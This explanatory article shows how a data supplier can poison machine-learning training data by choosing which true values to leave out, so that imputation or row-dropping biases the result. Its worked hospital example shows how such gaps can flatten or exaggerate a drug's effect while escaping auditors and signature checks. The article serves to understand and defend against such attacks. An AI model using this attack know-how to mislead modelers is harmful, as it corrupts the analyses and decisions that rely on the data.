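# How missing-data imputation creates an attack surface for data poisoning in machine learning

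## What is missing data, and how do learning pipelines fill it?

Missing data are entries in a dataset with no recorded value, such as a blood test that a patient never took or an income question that a survey respondent left blank. Most machine-learning methods need a complete table, so a learning pipeline (the chain of steps from raw data to trained model) has to deal with the gaps before training. It can drop the incomplete rows or fill the gaps with estimated values, which is called imputation. Either way, what the model learns depends partly on why the values are missing, and a malicious data supplier may be able to choose which values to leave out.

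Missing data is very common. *To impute or not to impute* (Chen and Cummings, 2025) cites a study of more than 1.7 million cases in the US National Cancer Database, in which 54.9% of patients had at least one missing or incomplete variable. Some parts of hospital records have more gaps, because each patient takes only a few of the hundreds of tests available. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (Fan, 2025) reports missingness rates as high as 80% for many individual test columns. The missingness rate is the share of entries that are absent, and it can describe one column or the whole table. If a ten-column table is missing a quarter of the values in one column and has no other gaps, the rate is 25% for that column and 2.5% for the table.

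### Why values go missing

An exact description of missing data needs two tables. The complete table X contains all the true values, including those the analyst never sees. The mask M has the same shape as X, with a 1 for each observed entry and a 0 for each missing one. The missingness mechanism is the rule, possibly random, that determines which entries are missing given the true values. It is written as the probability P(M | X).

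The statistician Donald Rubin sorted these mechanisms into three classes in 1976, and the field still uses his scheme. To illustrate all three, suppose a survey of body weight covers 500 men who weigh 84 kg on average and 500 women who weigh 70 kg on average, so the true mean is 77 kg.

Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the mask is independent of the data, that is, when P(M | X) = P(M). *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale that ran out of batteries. If the scale fails for 250 people regardless of who they are, the other 750 are a simple random sample of the survey, and their average will be close to 77 kg. The missing values make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. Fan adds that real data are rarely MCAR.

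In the next class, misleadingly named missing at random (MAR), the mask depends on the data, but only on the observed values X_obs: P(M | X) = P(M | X_obs). Fan's example is a survey in which men withhold their weight more often than women do, for reasons unrelated to their weight. If 250 of the 500 men decline and every woman answers, the 750 recorded weights average 74.7 kg, which is too low because men are underrepresented. The analyst can correct this because everyone's sex is recorded. The men who answered average 84 kg, so filling each gap with 84 brings the mean back to 77.

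Values are missing not at random (MNAR) when the mask also depends on values the analyst cannot see, typically the missing values themselves. In the survey, this happens if heavier people are more likely to decline. Suppose 250 men decline again, but those who decline average 94 kg and those who answer average 74 kg. Filling each gap with 74 kg, the average of the men who answered, gives a survey mean of 72 kg, which is 5 kg too low.

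The MAR and MNAR surveys produce the same mask, with 250 gaps, all among men. The modeler (the party that trains on the data) can't tell from the table alone whether the men who declined resemble the men who answered. A modeler who knows from another source what men generally weigh might notice that 74 kg is low.

### What a pipeline does with the gaps

Complete-case analysis drops every row that has a gap and trains on the rest. Many statistical packages do this by default, and it can discard much of the data. Chen and Cummings asked 70 machine-learning researchers and engineers how they would treat a table of 10,000 rows and 100 columns in which ten columns each lacked 10% of their values. If the gaps fall independently, only about 3,500 rows would be complete. In a second version of the question, thirty columns each lacked 30% of their values, and the expected number of complete rows under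 the same assumption is below one. Four respondents still considered deleting rows; one wrote, "I think we can still get away with dropping the rows with missing data."

Mean imputation keeps all the rows and fills each gap with the average of the observed values in its column. Median imputation uses the middle value instead, which a few extreme entries have little effect on. Both are quick, and the mean was the most popular simple fill among Chen and Cummings's respondents. But every filled entry in a column gets the same value. This shrinks the column's spread and, as Fan notes, distorts the variances and covariances on which later inference depends. In the MAR survey, mean imputation would assign 74.7 kg to every man who declined, ignoring his sex.

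Regression imputation fits a model that predicts a column from the others, using the rows in which that column is observed. For example, it might predict weight from sex, height and age. It then fills each gap with the model's prediction for that row. The model is usually linear, which introduces bias if the true relationship is not.

*The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) describes k-nearest-neighbour imputation, which finds the k rows most similar to the incomplete one by some distance measure. It then fills the gap with the average of their values in that column, or with their most frequent category if the column is not numerical.

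Regression is harder to use when several columns have gaps, because the predictors are then incomplete too. Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE) handles this by imputing one column at a time. It first fills every gap with a rough value. Then it predicts the missing entries in one column from the current values of all the other columns, and replaces the rough values with the predictions. It does the same for each remaining incomplete column, using the updated values, and repeats the whole cycle multiple times.

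The "multiple imputation" in MICE's name is a separate idea. *Impugan* (2025), a paper on a newer imputer, describes MICE as its most common implementation. A single filled-in table treats guesses as measurements, so any analysis of it will understate the uncertainty. Multiple imputation instead fills the gaps several times with random draws from the plausible values, fits a model to each completed copy, and pools the results, so that differences between the copies show up as uncertainty in the answer. Machine-learning modelers can similarly train one model per copy and combine the predictions. Chen and Cummings note that this takes more computation and makes the model harder to interpret.

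Full-information maximum likelihood (FIML) estimates a model's parameters without filling in the missing entries. The modeler assumes a family of probability distributions for a whole row, with unknown parameters θ, and looks for the θ that maximizes log P(X_obs; θ), the log-probability of the observed entries. If a man's height is recorded but his weight is not, his row contributes only the probability of his height, because the calculation sums over every value his weight could have taken.

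Some pipelines also tell the model which values were missing. They add a missing-value indicator, a column of ones and zeros that marks which entries of another column the pipeline filled, and train the model on both columns. Chen and Cummings give the example of people with low credit scores, who tend not to report them, so a missing score predicts something about the applicant. Adding an indicator for every incomplete column raises the risk of overfitting. Statisticians have not always favored the method. Van Buuren et al. (2006), for example, list indicator variables combined with mean-filled gaps among the "ad hoc" options.

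Decision trees can handle missing values without filling them in. A tree sorts rows by a series of questions such as "is the weight above 80 kg?", which can't be answered for a row with no weight. By default, XGBoost, a widely used library for models built from many trees, tries sending all such rows to one branch and then to the other, and keeps whichever works better on the training data. This behavior depends on settings that few people look at. If XGBoost is set to use a linear model instead of trees, it treats every missing value as zero, so a modeler who believes the library is handling the gaps is in effect filling them with zeros.

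### What the methods assume

Under MCAR, almost any of these methods is defensible, at least for estimating averages, because the observed values are a fair sample of all the values. *Starting Off on the Wrong Foot* (2026), a paper on pitfalls in data preparation, warns that complete-case analysis and simple fills such as the mean or median can give biased results under MAR as well as under MNAR. But Heymans and Twisk (2022), in *Handling missing data in clinical research*, point out that complete-case analysis remains valid in some MAR situations. In the weight survey, for example, the complete rows give the wrong overall mean but the right mean for men and the right mean for women.

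Regression imputation, MICE, standard multiple imputation and FIML are all built for MAR. Under MAR, the mask depends only on observed values, so among rows with similar observed values, those with a gap do not differ systematically from those without one. Methods that fill gaps can therefore fit a model to the rows where a value is present andَuse it to predict the missing values correctly on average, provided the model has the right form.

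For likelihood methods the argument is a short piece of algebra that goes back to Rubin. What the modeler sees is the observed values together with the mask. Under MAR, the probability of seeing them splits into a product:

P(X_obs, M) = P(X_obs; θ) × P(M | X_obs)

The parameters of interest, θ, appear only in the first factor. As long as the mechanism's parameters are unrelated to θ, the second factor does not affect which θ is best, and the modeler can ignore the mask. Statisticians therefore call such missingness ignorable. Under MNAR, the second factor contains unobserved values, so the product no longer separates, and a modeler who uses the first factor alone is generally maximizing the wrong function. Collecting more data does not help, because the estimate still converges to the wrong value, just as the weight survey would settle on 72 kg however many people it covered.

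Analysts routinely assume MAR even though real gaps may well be MNAR, partly because MNAR is hard to work with. *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (2025) adopts MAR after explaining that it is a weaker assumption than MCAR and still avoids the identifiability problems of MNAR. A quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it. Under MNAR, many different pairs of a true distribution and a missingness mechanism produce exactly the same observed table, as the two surveys with 250 silent men nearly did, so an analyst cannot tell from the table which pair is right. Modeling MNAR gaps therefore requires an assumption from outside the data, and the analyst usually has little basis for choosing one.

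Habit is another reason. *Exploiting the Data Gap* (Kovuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2024) repeats a textbook's claim that 99% of analysts assume MAR, directly or indirectly. The paper does not test the figure, which is probably best read as an expert's impression. Chen and Cummings's survey is smaller but first-hand. Of its 70 respondents, 14 had never heard of any of the mechanisms. Six said they understood the definitions and practical implications of all three, but only one of them mentioned checking the mechanism when describing how to treat an incomplete table. Thirty-six would have used a simple fill in at least one scenario without saying they would check first, which commits them to MCAR, a stronger assumption than MAR.

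Respondents were recruited through university mailing lists and social media, and nearly half were graduate students, so the percentages may not apply to industry. But published work does not seem much more careful. Chen and Cummings also cite a review of 152 machine-learning studies in clinical prediction. Fifty-six reported nothing about missing data, and only seven of the other 96 offered possible reasons for it. Many modelers seem to adopt their tools' assumptions about missing data without considering them.

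### How systematic are real gaps?

In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined 398 public census tables containing more than 1,100 columns with missing values. For each of those columns, they trained a classifier to predict from the row's other attributes whether the value was missing. The classifier reached an F1 score above 0.9 for 91% of the columns.

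F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the entries flagged as missing that really are missing, and recall is the share of the missing entries that the classifier flags. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. In the weight survey where 250 men gave no weight, a rule that flags every man's weight as missing finds all the missing entries (recall 1) but is wrong about half the men (precision 0.5), for an F1 of 0.67.

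Zhu and colleagues conclude that missing values are predominantly systematic, and scores that high are strong evidence against MCAR. But a nearly empty column yields a high F1 even if its gaps have no structure. For example, if 90% of the values are absent, a rule that predicts "missing" for every row scores about 0.95. Judging how much of the 91% reflects real dependence therefore requires knowing how full the columns were.

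Gaps can be predictable without being MNAR. The rule about men scores 0.67 in both the MAR and MNAR surveys because it uses only sex, which both surveys record. If a table left "occupation" blank for every child, a classifier could predict those blanks perfectly from age, but they would not be MNAR. Zhu and colleagues give real-world examples that could be MAR or MNAR. A "low-risk" flag in a medical record suppresses lab tests, which is compatible with MAR if the flag is in the table. Loan datasets omit repayment histories for the groups most likely to default, and Zhu and colleagues model this kind of missingness as MNAR. The census result shows that ordinary gaps have patterns, but not how often those patterns depend on the hidden values.

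### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means manipulating training data to change what a model learns. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it broadly as an attack during the training stage, which separates it from attacks that feed deceptive inputs to a finished model. Some attackers want to ruin the model's overall performance, while others want wrong answers on a few chosen cases and normal behaviour everywhere else. The simplest technique is to add rows, such as spam emails stuffed with words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on them starts blocking real messages. Label flipping assigns wrong labels to training examples. An attacker who cannot change the labels may alter the features instead. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, describes these "clean-label" attacks as stealthier because they survive inspections that would expose a flipped label. A backdoor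 attack plants a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of some training images, usually together with a false label. The model then behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. The poisoned share of the data can be small. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes 1% of the training set as a typical amount for an attack on a single chosen prediction. All of these attacks put new rows, labels or values into the training data, whereas an attacker who works through missing data only removes true values.

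## How can hiding true values change what a model learns?

A model can learn how two quantities are related only from rows that contain both. If a data supplier blanks out values mainly in the rows that support a relationship, the relationship looks weaker in the remaining complete rows, even though every remaining entry is true. *Deception by Omission* (Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues, 2023) introduced this as a deliberate attack on methods that infer which variables cause which. The same effect can occur in a table with only two columns.

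### One hundred patients

Suppose a hospital supplies 100 patient records. In each record, x is 1 if the patient took a drug and 0 if not, and y is 1 if the patient recovered and 0 if not. Thirty patients took the drug and recovered, 20 took it and did not recover, 20 recovered without it, and 30 did neither. The modeler fits a straight line, y = a + bx, by least squares. Because x is always 0 or 1, the slope b is the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it, which is 30/50 − 20/50 = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

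Now the supplier hides x for ten of the patients who took the drug and recovered, and for ten of those who neither took it nor recovered. This leaves 20 complete rows in each of the four groups. Among these rows, the recovery rate is 20/40 both with and without the drug, so the slope is 0. The averages don't reveal the change, since half of the recorded x values are still 1 and half of all patients still recovered. The missingness rate is 20% for the x column and 10% for the whole table.

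Dropping the 20 incomplete rows gives a slope of 0. Mean imputation fills each missing x with 0.5, which adds 20 points in the middle of the plot, half with y = 1 and half with y = 0, and the line stays flat. Regression imputation can predict x only from y. In the 80 complete rows, half of the patients who recovered took the drug, and so did half of those who didn't recover, so this method also fills every gap with 0.5. Full-information maximum likelihood (FIML) estimates the link between x and y from the same 80 rows, so its slope is also 0.

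Losing 20 values of x at random would change the slope much less. On average, it would remove six rows from each group of 30 and four from each group of 20, which preserves the recovery rates of 0.6 and 0.4. The slope has a standard deviation of about 0.05 across random draws, so a slope of 0 would be four standard deviations from the expected 0.2.

The supplier can also exaggerate the drug's benefit by hiding x for ten patients who took the drug and didn't recover, and for ten who recovered without taking it. This raises the slope to at least 0.5.

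| Which 20 values of x are missing | Drop rows | Mean imputation | Regression imputation from y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Random (typical draw) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 10 took it and recovered, 10 did neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 took it and did not recover, 10 recovered without it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The columns for dropping rows and mean imputation agree in every line of the table, and with a single feature they always will. The least-squares slope is

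b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the column averages. Filling gaps with the observed average leaves x̄ unchanged, so every filled row has x − x̄ = 0 and adds nothing to either sum. The filled rows do bring their y values back into ȳ. But the deviations x − x̄ of the complete rows add up to zero, so moving ȳ by a constant leaves the upper sum as it was. The intercept a can still differ between the two methods. Logistic regression, which predicts a probability along an S-shaped curve, does not obey the rule exactly, because a change in its intercept generally moves its slope too.

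### Which rows carry weight

In 2026 Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, in *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies Using Adversarial Missingness Attacks*, described the effect in general terms. Training usually means choosing the parameters θ that minimize the average of a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits a row (the squared error, in the hospital example). Let X be the true values in one row and M the matching row of the mask, with M = 1 meaning that nothing in the row is missing. A modeler who drops incomplete rows minimizes the average loss over the complete ones. As the number of rows grows, that average approaches

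E[loss(X; θ) | M = 1] = E[P(M = 1 | X) × loss(X; θ)] / P(M = 1)

where E is the average over the population the rows come from. The equality is Bayes' theorem: a type of row makes up a share of the complete rows equal to its share of all rows, times its chance of staying complete, divided by the overall chance of staying complete. That last quantity is the same for every θ, so it has no influence on which θ comes out best. The modeler is therefore minimizing the ordinary loss with a weight on each row, and the weight is the row's probability of staying complete, which the attacker sets.

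In the hospital table, the weights are 2/3 for the two groups of 30 and 1 for the two groups of 20. A modeler who had all 100 complete rows and applied those weights on purpose would also find a slope of 0.

No weight can exceed 1, so the attacker can make one type of row more prominent only by hiding others. Each target therefore requires a minimum number of gaps. To turn groups of 30, 20, 20 and 30 into equal quarters, the smaller groups must grow from 20% to 25% of the complete rows, a factor of 1.25. At most 1/1.25, or 80%, of the rows can then stay complete, so the attacker needs at least 20 gaps. A slope near 0 takes slightly fewer if the attacker accepts a change in the averages. Hiding x for 17 of the patients who took the drug and recovered leaves recovery rates of 13/33 with the drug and 20/50 without it, and a slope of −0.006. But only 40% of the recorded x values are then 1, compared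 with 50% in the full data, and someone who knows how many patients took the drug could notice.

Uneven weights do not always bias the result. Suppose the hospital hides x for 20 of the 50 patients who took the drug, regardless of whether they recovered. On average, 18 of the remaining 30 recovered, so the rate is still 0.6 and the slope is still 0.2, even though these gaps are MNAR because they depend on the hidden value itself. *The 'Why' behind including 'Y' in your imputation model* (D'Agostino McGowan, Lotspeich and Hepler, 2023) gives a MAR example in which a feature is missing for half of one group and a quarter of another, and the complete rows still give the right slope. In both cases, the gaps are unrelated to the outcome among rows with the same value of the feature.

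To change the slope of a correctly specified model by deleting rows, an attacker needs gaps that depend on the outcome as well as the feature. To flatten a rising line, the attacker hides rows above the line on its right side and below it on its left, because those rows make it steeper. Finding the best rows to hide in a table with many columns takes an optimization algorithm. If the true relationship is curved but the modeler fits a straight line, gaps that depend only on the feature can be enough to change the slope, because they determine which part of the curve the line fits.

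The formula describes the limit as the number of rows grows. It assumes that the rows are independent draws from one population, that the attacker draws each row's mask using only that row's values, and that some share of rows stays complete. The law of large numbers then gives convergence for any fixed θ. For linear and logistic regression, whose losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), the fitted parameters normally converge too. A neural network's loss can have many minima, and we cannot tell from this argument which one training will reach.

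If the attacker hid each x in the two groups of 30 with probability 1/3, instead of hiding exactly ten in each group, the slope would vary by chance but would be within about 0.05 of 0 in most draws. With 10,000 rows in the same proportions, it would usually be within 0.005 of 0.

### What enters the gaps

Dropping a row with a missing value discards the row's outcome too. Imputation keeps the row, so an attacker who hides a value also influences what replaces it.

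Under mean imputation, Koyuncu and colleagues show that the fill for column j approaches E[X_j | M_j = 1], the average of the values that the attacker leaves visible. In terms of the mechanism, this is

E[X_j × P(M_j = 1 | X)] / P(M_j = 1)

In the body-weight survey where the heavier men declined to answer, the recorded weights average 71.3 kg, so mean imputation would assign 71.3 kg to men who weigh 94 kg on average.

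The balanced attack on the hospital table left the fill at its correct value of 0.5. The 17-gap version lowers it to 0.40, and the two simplest methods then give the same slope but different predictions. A modeler who drops the incomplete rows predicts a recovery rate of about 40% for everyone. A modeler who fills them in predicts about 50%, because the 17 recovered patients are still in the table.

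With more than one feature, even the slopes can differ, because a filled row still has real values in its other columns. The row lacks the true value of the missing feature, so the fitted model assigns part of that feature's effect to other features correlated with it. Kovuncu and colleagues predicted California house prices from eight features and, as a baseline, hid 18.1% of the median income values at random. After mean imputation, the income coefficient fell from 0.45 to 0.35 on average, and the coefficient for the average number of rooms went from −0.12 to 0.05. Dropping the same rows would have left both coefficients unchanged on average.

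An attacker can make a feature look irrelevant by hiding some of its values. Koyuncu and colleagues demonstrated this on a logistic regression with two features, hiding one feature in 8.4% of the rows. After mean imputation, that feature's coefficient was close to zero, with a p-value of 0.688, and accuracy fell by only 0.4%. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true coefficient were zero, so 0.688 means the data are compatible with a zero coefficient but doesn't show that the coefficient is zero. Many analysts would still drop the feature.

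*Random features models* (2024) reports that mean imputation leads to inconsistent parameter estimates, meaning they don't converge to the true values however much data is added. But it also cites a proof that almost any single imputation can still give consistent predictions if the learner that follows is flexible enough. Such a learner can treat the fill value as a sign that the entry was missing and learn a separate prediction for that case.

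That reassurance applies when the gaps in new rows arise the same way as those in the training data. An attacker who plants gaps only in the training data breaks this condition. In the balanced hospital attack, a flexible model would learn a recovery rate of 50% at x = 0, at x = 1 and at the fill value of 0.5. For new patients with complete records, the true rates are still 40% and 60%.

Regression imputation gives the attacker's weights a second way into the result. The imputer has to learn from rows in which column j is present, so it is doing a complete-case analysis of its own. Kovuncu and colleagues show that, with many rows, its coefficients β approach the solution of a weighted least-squares problem:

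minimize over β: E[P(M_j = 1 | X) × (X_j − β · X_rest)²]

Here X_rest contains the columns that are always observed, and each row's weight is the probability that its value in column j is observed. The attacker's choice of weights distorts the imputer, which then fills in the missing values with distorted estimates.

The last line of the hospital table shows the result. Among the complete rows, three-quarters of the recovered patients had taken the drug, so the imputer assigns x = 0.75 to the ten recovered patients whose x is missing, although none of them took it. It assigns 0.25 to the ten who took the drug and did not recover. These 20 rows now support the exaggerated benefit, so the slope is 0.59 under regression imputation, compared with 0.50 when the modeler drops them.

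Imputers often fill gaps in a feature using other features but not the outcome. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues advise this when no random noise is added to the fills, and their example shows why it works with ordinary gaps. The slope of a line fitted to one feature is the covariance of the feature and the outcome divided by the variance of the feature. In their example, the true covariance is 2.5 and the true variance is 1.25, so the slope is 2. The feature is missing more often in one of two groups, and the imputer fills each gap with the average for its group. This shrinks the covariance to 1.75 and the variance to 0.875. Both are 0.7 times their true size, so the slope is still 2.

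Planted gaps can shrink the variance of x and its covariance with y by different factors. In the hospital table, the variance is 0.25 and the covariance is 0.05. Mean imputation after 20 random gaps reduces them to about 0.20 and 0.04, which leaves their ratio unchanged. After the balanced attack, the variance is again 0.20, so the filled column has the same spread as with random gaps, but the covariance is 0.

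The limits for imputed data need one more assumption than the limit for dropped rows. Each imputed value depends on the whole observed column, so the rows of an imputed table are not independent and the simple law of large numbers does not apply. Koyuncu and colleagues first treat the imputer as fixed in advance, which makes the rows independent again, and then substitute the value that the real imputer approaches as the data grow. This is an approximation, so its accuracy on a table of ordinary size has to be checked by experiment.

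### Guesses counted as measurements

Once the gaps are full, standard software computes standard errors and p-values as if every entry had been measured.

The textbook section *1.3 Ad-hoc solutions* shows the distortion in a table of daily air measurements from 1973, in which 24% of the ozone values are missing. Filling the gaps with the mean cuts the standard deviation of ozone from 33 to 28.7 and its correlation with solar radiation from 0.35 to 0.30. Filling them with predictions from solar radiation instead raises the correlation to 0.39, because the filled points lie on the regression line. The book calls regression imputation "probably the most dangerous" of the simple methods, because its output looks plausible but artificially strengthens relationships.

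This also explains the 0.25 in the hospital table, where the gaps were random. The imputer fills x with 0.6 for recovered patients and 0.4 for the others, without the scatter of real values. The covariance stays at 0.05, but the variance of x falls to 0.202, so the slope rises to 0.25. *Predicting missing values* (van Buuren, 2026) reports the same bias in simulations where half of one column was missing at random. When the filled column was a weak predictor, its slope was 0.57 instead of 0.33.

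The p-values are affected too. With all 100 hospital records, the slope of 0.2 has a p-value of 0.046. After 20 random gaps, dropping the incomplete rows gives about 0.08, which is reasonable with less data. Regression imputation gives 0.026, so the table with 20 guessed values appears to offer stronger evidence for the drug than the original table of 100 real values.

An attacker can add this false certainty to the other two effects. In the exaggerating attack, dropping rows already lowers the p-value to about two in a million, purely through the choice of which rows count. Regression imputation lowers it to about six in a billion. Most of the distortion therefore comes from the weights, and the imputed values make it worse.

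Filled values can make a result look too certain or not certain enough. The textbook lists the standard errors after a single imputation as too small, but its summary of regression weights is about cases where the outcome column is incomplete. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues studied an incomplete feature and found that the standard error of its coefficient can be too small or too large. In the balanced hospital attack, the standard error is about 0.113 whether the modeler drops the incomplete rows or fills the gaps with 0.5.

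The usual remedy is to add random noise to each prediction so that the filled-in values scatter as much as real ones. In van Buuren's simulations, this lowered the slope from 0.57 to 0.32, almost exactly the true value. Multiple imputation also fills in values this way.

Adding noise to the imputed values does not undo the attacker's weights, because the random draws come from an imputer fitted to the rows the attacker left complete. After the balanced attack, that imputer gives both values of x equal probability, whether or not the patient recovered. Its random fills bring each of the four groups back to 25 patients on average, and the slope is still 0. Multiple imputation would account for the uncertainty in the imputed values, but the estimated slope would still be wrong.

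Larger datasets make this worse. If the hospital had 10,000 records in the same proportions and hid 2,000 values of x in the balanced pattern, a modeler who dropped the incomplete rows would get a 95% confidence interval for the slope of about −0.02 to 0.02, far from the true value of 0.2.

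## Who could control the gaps, and how does this differ from altering labels or features?

The hospital was able to flatten the drug's effect because it saw all the records before the modeler did and chose what to pass on. Koyuncu and colleagues (2023) built a threat model around that position. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they know and can do, and what they want. In this one, the attacker is the data supplier, the modeler trains on whatever the supplier sends, and an optional auditor checks whether the trained model is plausible.

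### What the supplier can do and know

The supplier holds true records and can blank out any of their entries, but cannot change a value or add a row. The supplier also has to limit the number of gaps, because modelers may reject a table that looks too incomplete. Koyuncu and colleagues therefore cap the expected missingness rate of the whole table, but they don't say what rate a modeler would reject. A moderate overall rate can also hide very incomplete columns. In their experiment on 11-column cell-signaling data, the attack blanked 51% of the entries in three columns, which was only 13.9% of the table.

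In a white-box attack, the supplier knows what kind of model the modeler will fit and how the modeler will handle the gaps. In a black-box attack, the supplier knows neither. Koyuncu and colleagues assume a white-box attack in their 2024 preprint and list this as a limitation. A real supplier might have partial knowledge, for example because the modeler's earlier publications mention dropping incomplete rows.

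In the 2023 attack, the supplier doesn't know the modeler's exact algorithm, but assumes that the modeler treats the gaps as missing at random (MAR) and looks for the causal structure that makes the observed entries most probable. The supplier designs the gaps to work against this assumed method and hopes that the real algorithm behaves similarly. In 2026, Koyuncu and colleagues reported that attacks designed for one way of handling gaps often worked against others.

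Zhu and colleagues use a different method that also requires no knowledge of the pipeline's inner workings. Their stress-testing tool tries a pattern of corruption, runs the whole pipeline and checks the resulting score. An outside supplier could do the same only with a working copy of the modeler's pipeline.

The early attacks also assume that the supplier controls every row. Many datasets combine several sources, and a supplier who controls only some of the rows can do less. Suppose four hospitals each contribute 100 patient records in the same proportions as the earlier hospital table. One hospital is malicious and hides whether the patient took the drug (x) in all 60 of its records that support the drug's benefit. The merged table has 90 complete rows in each of the two groups that support the drug and 80 in each of the other two. If the modeler drops the incomplete rows, the slope falls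 from 0.2 to 0.06. The malicious hospital can't lower it further this way because it has no more supporting records to hide.

If the supplier controls a random share q of the rows, at least 1 − q of each type of row will stay complete on average. Balancing the four groups means losing a third of the rows in the two larger ones, so the supplier needs to control at least a third of the table. Partial control also makes the gaps easier to notice. They make up 15% of the merged x column but 60% of the malicious hospital's x column, so a modeler who compared the hospitals would see that the malicious one is unusual.

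In 2026, Koyuncu and colleagues tested attacks by suppliers who controlled 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the rows and knew their share. With mean imputation, the attack reversed the sign of the estimated effect for three of the four estimators tested, even at 25%.

### What the supplier wants

A supplier may want to hide an effect. The 2023 attack removes an arrow from the causal graph that the modeler infers, and some of the 2026 attacks make an important feature look irrelevant. A supplier may also want to reverse an estimate. Another 2026 experiment targeted an average treatment effect (ATE), the mean change in an outcome caused by giving a treatment rather than withholding it. The true ATE was −1.61 percentage points, and the attacker wanted the modeler to find +10. Others may want the model to make particular predictions or just to be less accurate.

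All of these attackers, except a supplier who wants to lower accuracy, want the rest of the model to look normal. Koyuncu and colleagues mention that poor predictions or unintended differences from the model that the full data would have produced could give an attacker away. So when the supplier in their paper wants a coefficient to be zero, the target model's other coefficients are those that best fit the real data with that coefficient fixed at zero.

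The auditor may also have some independent records. In the 2023 threat model, the auditor can use them to measure how far the modeler's fitted distribution q is from the true distribution p. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p, q) = Σ p × log(p / q)

where the sum runs over all possible rows. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. The supplier wants to keep it below some tolerance β.

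In the hospital table, p is 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for the four groups. The closest distribution in which the drug has no effect is 0.25 for each group, and the divergence is 0.6 × log(0.3/0.25) + 0.4 × log(0.2/0.25), or about 0.02. An auditor with 100 independent records would have a roughly even chance of detecting a difference this small with a standard test at the 5% level. With 1,000 records, the auditor would almost certainly detect it. Hiding a strong effect is harder. If 80% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, the divergence would be about 0.19, and the auditor would need only ten or eleven records for the same chance of detection.

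Koyuncu and colleagues have the supplier first find the distribution closest to the true one among those that lack the unwanted arrow, and then design gaps that lead the modeler to it. They do not choose a value for β. Using the closest distribution makes the false model as plausible as the goal allows, but a well-equipped auditor might still reject it. The 2023 experiments have no auditor, so they don't show how often that would happen.

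### Signed records

An attacker who can rewrite data has little reason to only hide it. Koyuncu and colleagues' main example of an attacker who cannot rewrite data involves digital signatures. A digital signature is a number computed from a piece of data and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to the data, but an attacker without the secret key cannot feasibly produce a valid signature for different data.

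Suppose a network of sensors signs each reading before it reaches the supplier. If the supplier changes a temperature from 38.2 to 37.0, the signature no longer matches. An invented reading would also lack a valid signature. But if the supplier leaves the temperature out, the modeler has no signature to check for it, and all the remaining signatures are valid. The empty cell could mean that the sensor failed, the transmission was lost or the supplier removed the value.

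This argument depends on what each signature covers. If a weather station signs its temperature, pressure and humidity together, the supplier can't blank the temperature without invalidating the signature for all three, so it has to drop the whole record or leave it alone. In their 2024 preprint, Koyuncu and colleagues describe contributors signing each feature separately, which suits the attack.

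The attacker must also be someone other than the signer. A signature proves only where a value came from, so a hospital that signs its own records can sign false ones. The argument therefore applies best to a middleman who collects signed data from others and passes it on.

To show that nothing is missing, the source would have to sign information about its complete output. For example, it could number its readings consecutively and sign each reading together with its number. If reading 1,047 never arrived, the modeler would know it had existed, though not why it was missing.

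Koyuncu and colleagues also mention medical records, where an attacker may avoid changing values because a later audit could expose the changes. This example is weaker, because an audit that compares the table with the original charts would reveal both omitted and altered values. The main advantage of omitting values is that missing ones are easier to explain than false ones, since hospitals often lose test results or forget to copy them.

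### Who could be in that position?

The 2023 paper's examples of sensors and medical records are plausible settings for the attack, not actual attacks. How well placed someone is to carry out the attack depends largely on what they can see before deciding what to hide. Gaps that bias a slope usually have to depend on both the feature and the outcome, so the attacker must know both or be able to guess them well.

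A data vendor that buys records from many sources and resells them would be very well placed to control the gaps, because it sees complete rows, including outcomes, and decides what to release. It could also blame the gaps on its sources. An employee who writes the query that extracts a training table from a company's database would be in a similar position. Both attackers are hypothetical. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) lists other ways to reach training data, such as contributing to open data collection or publishing a tainted dataset for others to use. A publisher can blank any entry in the dataset, but a contributor can usually leave out only their own.

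A hospital that reports to a registry is in a similar position if it files after the outcomes are known. If it has to report each treatment on the day it is given, it can't yet know which patients will recover. Hospitals do produce systematic gaps, such as when doctors skip lab tests for patients flagged as low-risk, but a hospital that plants gaps to mislead a modeler is hypothetical.

Someone who can stop a sensor from reporting may not be able to read it, and would then need other information to decide when to act. A hypothetical factory, for instance, knows when it is releasing smoke. If it cut the power to a nearby air monitor at those times, the recorded average pollution level would be too low even though every reading was genuine.

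Research has documented people withholding their own data, although in the cases it describes they do so after the model is trained. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) discusses applicants to US colleges, most of which require a score from at least one of two tests, the SAT and the ACT. Many applicants take both and then decide whether to report both scores or only the better one. The college can't distinguish an applicant who hides a bad ACT score from one who never took the ACT. The paper also mentions people who leave information out of credit applications, and students who switch a course to pass/fail after learning how they did.

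In Krishnaswamy and colleagues' model, the college has already learned its admission rule from past records, which they assume are truthful, and the applicants know the rule. Applicants can leave any of their entries blank. If the college accepts everyone who reports only a high ACT score, it will also accept everyone with a high ACT score and a low SAT score, because those applicants will leave out the SAT. The college can avoid this by using a rule f under which hiding data never helps, meaning that f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x′ is a copy of x with some entries blanked. One of their methods does this with a form of logistic regression in which all features and coefficients are positive, so reporting a score can only help an applicant.

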